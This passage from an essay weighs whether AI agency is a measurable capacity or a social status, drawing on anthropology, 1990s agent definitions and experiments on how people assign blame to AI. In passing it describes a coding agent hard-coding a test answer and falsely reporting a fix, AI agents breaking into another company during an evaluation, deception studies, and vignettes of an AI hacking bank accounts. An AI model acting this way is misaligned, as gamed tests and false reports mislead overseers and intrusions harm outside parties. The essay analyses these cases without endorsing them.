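The argument draws on anthropology and sociology. Laura Ahearn, a linguistic anthropologist, wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". She wanted researchers to study how particular societies assign agency instead of asking who has more or less of it. Grammar can provide some evidence of how they assign it. In languages with ergative marking, speakers mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Timaite and Castelle say that in some of these languages, such as Samoan, the marking can show whom a speaker regards as an agent. English speakers can easily hide whom they regard as the agent by saying "the rock was thrown".

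Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber reached a similar position in their 2016 work on autonomous weapons. They treat agency and autonomy as effects of how people talk about machines and work with them, and reject the idea that autonomy is an intrinsic capacity of a machine. In 2024, Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski proposed studying the "social licensing" of agency. They ask when people start to treat an AI system as something that can answer for its actions, and leave aside whether it "really" is an agent. Not everyone can grant such a licence. Timaite and Castelle mention that California allowed self-driving cars to operate within limits and later withdrew that permission.

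Anicker and Flaßhoff also ran an experiment with ChatGPT, reported in 2024. In a questionnaire afterwards, some participants attributed an agent-like quality to the chatbot and others did not. Timaite and Castelle take this as a sign that agency depends on who is judging. But people would also disagree if agency were a real property that is hard to detect, as jurors can disagree about whether a defendant was at the scene of a crime.

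Even if agency is a status, it could still be measurable. The price of a house depends on what people will pay, yet it is a number and it can rise. Timaite and Castelle themselves say that people are increasingly ascribing agency to language models. In that sense a model's agency could increase, and a survey could measure by how much. On their view, though, the increase can't be inferred from the model alone.

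### Flexibility and accountability

Timaite and Castelle take their own definition from Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions. Flexibility is the capacity to determine behaviour and its outcomes. It has three elements:

- control: determining whether some perceptible behaviour occurs;
- composition: designing that behaviour to accomplish something;
- anticipation: foreseeing how others will react to it.

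Accountability concerns how other people interpret the behaviour and respond to it. It also has three elements:

- evaluation: others praise or blame the agent, and it gives reasons on demand;
- entitlement: the agent has a right to do certain things, which it or others can invoke;
- obligation: the agent has a duty to do certain things, which it or others can invoke.

*Accountability* has a similar meaning in political science. *Follow the Norm* (2026) cites Mark Bovens, who defines it as a relationship between two parties. One has to explain and defend what it did, and the other, called a forum, can question it and judge its answers. Examining only one of the parties cannot reveal this relationship.

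Timaite and Castelle turned the six elements into a grid and used it to assess six definitions of an agent from the 1990s.

| Definition | Control | Composition | Anticipation | Evaluation | Entitlement | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maes; Russell and Norvig; Smithers; Wooldridge and Jennings; Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

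Cristiano Castelfranchi's work on systems of several interacting agents probably explains the difference. He treats autonomy as a social notion. An agent whose actions help another can expect help in return, and this expectation is the only element of accountability in the grid.

The grid shows that computer scientists mostly left accountability out. Timaite and Castelle's conclusion that these definitions are incoherent follows only if one already accepts that agency requires accountability. Someone who defines an agent to tell a payroll program from a robot has no obvious need to mention accountability. The sample is also small, because Timaite and Castelle chose definitions they considered exemplary.

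The grid marks obligation as absent, which is also debatable because Wooldridge and Jennings list it among the human concepts that people might use to describe an agent in the strong sense. Timaite and Castelle could reply that writing "obligation" into a program's design is different from holding the program to a duty.

### Whether deception studies assume their result

Timaite and Castelle make a related complaint about experiments that report deception by language models. Their main example is a 2024 study in which Hagendorff told a model that it wanted to achieve something and that doing so involved deceiving someone. They argue that researchers who write such a prompt treat the model as an agent before the experiment begins, because they assume that it can anticipate what others will do, is obliged to follow the instruction, and is entitled to carry it out. They compare the researchers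 to Azande witch-doctors, who use divination to uncover a hidden intention they already assume is there.

The objection is sound against the conclusion that the model wanted to deceive, because the prompt supplied that goal. It is weaker against conclusions about ability. A model that couldn't keep track of what another person believes would do badly at misleading that person, however the researcher worded the prompt.

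The objection also has less force when nobody asks for deception. Suppose the coding agent writes one test's expected answer into the date function and then reports that it has fixed the bug. An observer can establish that the report is false without granting the agent any status. To determine whether the agent meant to mislead the user, an investigator would also need evidence about its internal states.

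Kockelman doubts there could be much of this kind to find. He argues that language models have access to the words around a word but hardly any access to the things the words refer to. He concludes that a model always relates to reality in the same tenuous way, and that only its users sort its outputs into perceptions and hallucinations. Timaite and Castelle note that his argument concerns models without outside software. But the coding agent can run a command and read the result, so some of its text depends on what is in the files.

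### Tools with purposes set from outside

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. For him, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems have none of these. Developers and operators set their purposes, and a system like ChatGPT gives varied answers only because developers built in some randomness. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer adjusts it like any other tool.

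Rehak also says that AI systems cannot lie, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. The organisation that deploys the system may know the truth, so people should direct their complaints there.

This view fits the thermostat, but parts of it are hard to apply to the coding agent. Rehak says that internal representations are entirely absent, but Arghal and colleagues decoded approximate maps of a maze from a language model's activations. They did not show that the model used those maps to choose its moves, but their results make a flat denial difficult to defend. The claim about purposes also needs qualifying. A user sets the coding agent's task, but an employee who works towards her manager's target is still an agent. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set up the evaluation but presumably did not want its agents to break into another company. Rehak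 would attribute such behaviour to complexity or error, which may be right but would not help an assessor predict the next attack.

Rehak denies agency to current systems, as do Timaite and Castelle, but they disagree about what agency is. Rehak lists properties that a system would need and says that today's systems lack them, so a future system could in principle acquire them. Timaite and Castelle think no list of individual properties would be enough. All three are concerned that talk of agents distracts people from the organisations responsible.

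### How people assign causes and blame

If agency is an attribution, experiments can at least show what influences it. Psychologists often treat people's perceptions of minds as having two dimensions, agency (the apparent capacity to plan and act) and experience (the apparent capacity to sense and feel). In a survey of 975 people reported in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated AI systems as having more agency than inanimate objects but less than ants.

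*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested whether people's judgements depend on how much an AI decides for itself. Participants in Britain and the United States read about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. In one version, Brown told the AI to hack the bank. In another, he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and it chose the method. In the last, he only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI set its own goal of gaining influence. Just over 50 people read each version and rated Brown and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

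| Who decided what | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose goal and method | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human chose goal, AI chose method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose goal and method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the human less and the AI more once the AI chose the method. Blame didn't shift further when the AI also chose the goal, although that would be a large step on most scales of autonomy. People's attributions therefore seem a poor measure of a system's autonomy, at least in this story.

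In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the vague instruction to make money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had hacked the bank. They rated the AI's blame for giving the instruction at 26, compared with 50 for Brown when he had given it. A theory of agency as status can explain why participants blamed Brown more than the AI for the same acts. But Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw humans as freer to depart from instructions. If so, the participants were judging a capacity, and they could have been wrong about it.

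The way a system is described also matters. When Carro and Lagnado presented the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, Brown's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 and his blame fell from 50 to 28 in the version where the AI chose the method. He had given the same instruction in both cases. The groups were recruited separately, so the comparison is less secure than a single randomised experiment, but a drop this large suggests that lawyers could benefit from how they describe a product.

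### Talk of agents as a shield for companies

Timaite and Castelle expect companies and their lawyers to argue over where blame belongs when AI agents fail badly. They warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by treating its product as the party that acted. Legal personhood for AI would make this easier, though they agree with legal scholars who think it unlikely in the near future. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same danger, using the example of a self-driving car. After an accident, people may talk about the car's poor judgement when the responsibility lies with its developers, the company or its operators.

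Some of the evidence from Carro and Lagnado is reassuring, since participants did not excuse a developer whose AI had done the hacking. The developer, a new character in the story, had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. When the user, Brown, explicitly ordered the hack, participants rated his blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the version where the AI chose the method, the developer had skipped proper security tests, and participants rated the developer and the AI as similarly strong causes. However, participants gave the user lower ratings than when the story had no developer.

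However, the participants learned exactly what the developer had done wrong, which a company would dispute in court. They also rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the AI without blaming the others less, whereas a jury that divides fault has to make the shares add up to 100%.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied this second situation with 199 mock jurors in the United States. Each juror divided fault for two accidents among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) had initially assigned some fault to the AI in at least one.

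Three jurors who judged a case about a leaked manuscript gave identical first answers but different second ones.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share, even though there was more fault to divide. Some of the AI's fault "leaked" to the victim or user in 71 of 97 such answers (73%) if the company ought to absorb all of it, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if proportional shares are the fair standard.

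These figures partly support the worry that AI can shield companies from blame. In about a quarter of cases, blaming the AI left the company with less than its proportional share of the fault, and a victim who is assigned more of the fault usually receives less money. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI on the list both times, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers.

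The jurors also gave very different reasons. In a case about deleted business data, one assigned 65% of the fault to the AI and none separately to the company, reasoning that the company wasn't directly involved in the deletion. Another assigned the AI 35% but added that it could delete the files only if the company's settings allowed it.

Neither experiment tested the shield claim directly, because neither varied whether a company called its product an agent or a tool. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same account of an accident with only that word changed. Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors how much agency they saw in the AI systems they used every day, and found at most a weak link with the fault they assigned to the AI (a correlation of 0.12). This is some evidence against a theory that ties agency so closely to accountability. But the question was about everyday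 systems, not the ones in the stories, and it concerned planning and self-control, which are closer to flexibility.

The law can also stop a company from avoiding liability by blaming its AI system, without settling what agency is. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for the harm an employee does at work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the employee's share to the employer's. If courts treated AI systems the same way, a juror could assign 65% of the fault to the AI and the company would still have to pay for that share.

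### Predicting effects and assigning accountability

Suppose two hospitals run identical copies of the coding agent with the same permissions. Staff at one hospital call it a colleague and blame it for mistakes, while staff at the other call it a script. If both copies receive the same request and the same files, they are equally likely to delete patients' records. An assessor who wants to prevent this needs to know what the software does when an instruction is vague, and cannot learn that from how staff describe it.

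Attributions can still change the outcome indirectly. The staff who think of the software as a colleague might trust it more and stop reading its requests for approval, so their hospital could lose more records. Attribution is therefore worth studying as one cause of harm among others. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that how people perceive a system depends heavily on its interface, so designers are morally responsible for choices that encourage mistakes about its status.

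Timaite and Castelle are right about accountability, however, because it depends on arrangements outside the system. One hospital's contract might make the supplier pay for lost records while the other's makes the hospital pay, and no test of the software would reveal the difference. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) also defines accountability for agents externally, as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. A court could not use a score for planning or directness of impact to determine who should answer for the damage.

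But people often decide whether to hold something accountable by considering its capacities. We don't blame a baby for breaking a vase, because the baby couldn't have foreseen it. Medieval courts in Europe sometimes put pigs on trial for killing children. Most people today would say those courts were mistaken about pigs, which is hard to explain if being an agent only means being treated as one. Timaite and Castelle can explain it by appealing to flexibility, since a pig cannot anticipate a court's reaction. But flexibility is a set of capacities, which researchers can test for.

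This weakens their claim that talk of increasing agency makes no sense. Composition, the ability to design one's behaviour to accomplish something, is close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. If a new model can repair a program from a one-line request but its predecessor needed step-by-step instructions, the new model has more of at least one element of agency as Enfield and Kockelman define it.

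### One word for two things

Much of the disagreement seems to come from using "agency" for both dimensions. Chan and colleagues mostly mean something like flexibility, while Timaite and Castelle mean a combination in which accountability is essential. *Extended Creativity* (2025) describes a similar division by the sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, who separate causal agency, the basic capacity to produce effects, from intentional agency, a capacity to act with purpose that people often attribute to an entity.

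If everyone used separate words for flexibility and accountability, a model could become more flexible while still having no accountability, and neither side would need to object. Some disputes would remain, including one about the consequences of the shared word. Carro and Lagnado found that people shifted blame to an AI when they learned that it had chosen the method. An engineer who says that a model has more agency may mean only that it needs fewer instructions, but a juror may hear that its maker is less to blame. The safest remedy is to name the capacity, such as "the software can edit files without approval."

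Another dispute is whether flexibility belongs to individual systems. Timaite and Castelle compare a person walking, a person driving and a person sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car. Control is spread across more parties with each case, and in the last, an absent company holds part of it. They conclude that agency can be distributed among humans and machines. Distributed agency can still be measured, provided the measurements cover the whole arrangement.

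The hardest question is whether any capacity could justify holding a system itself to account. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* answers no, arguing that accountability exists to maintain or improve society and that only humans are suitable subjects for it. Timaite and Castelle, however, predict that AI agency will become coherent only when people consistently ascribe accountability to such systems or the law enforces it, which they say could happen without full legal personhood. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) sets out a research programme for software that gives accounts, demands them from others and uses the process to improve. Such software might explain itself very well, but it would be answerable only if some forum could judge it and the judgment affected what it did next.

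### The thermostat and the coding agent

The six elements of the grid separate the two test systems clearly on flexibility and less clearly on accountability.

| Element | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes: it determines when the boiler runs | Yes, though the user can block each action when approvals are on |
| Composition | No: its designer composed the behaviour | Yes: it puts together a series of steps towards a repair |
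| Anticipation | No | Some: it can answer a reviewer's likely objection in advance |
| Evaluation | Hardly: a householder may curse it, but nobody asks for its reasons | Partly: users criticise it and it gives reasons, which may not be the real ones |
| Entitlement | No | Partly: a user can say that it is allowed to edit certain files |
| Obligation | No | Doubtful: it receives instructions, but others bear the cost if it ignores them |

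Timaite and Castelle suggest questions that users can ask about their own AI agents. One is whether they would praise or blame the agent for what it does. They think praise and blame would be pointless with current models, which don't keep learning after training. That is mostly true of the coding agent, although criticism stays in the transcript and can change its next edit. Another question is whether the agent can truly answer for its actions, which they doubt because a model's explanations often have little connection with its earlier outputs. The last is whether anyone would give the agent a gift and expect one in return, an idea that is as absurd for the coding agent as it is for the thermostat.

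*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a more general reason for the weak entries in the lower half of the table. In conversation, people keep track of what each speaker has committed to and is entitled to say. People can assess an AI system's outputs in this way, but the system doesn't keep track of commitments and entitlements itself. A user can hold the coding agent to its claim that the tests pass, but on this view the agent does not hold the user to anything, even if it writes that the user promised to supply a missing file.

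The thermostat's status as an agent is about as stable as its mechanism, because almost nobody is tempted to hold it to account. The coding agent's status could change even if its code stayed the same. If a hospital required the software to justify every deletion to a committee that could suspend it, the entries for evaluation and obligation would become stronger the same day. The software would be just as likely to delete the wrong file until the committee suspended it or someone changed its instructions, permissions or model.
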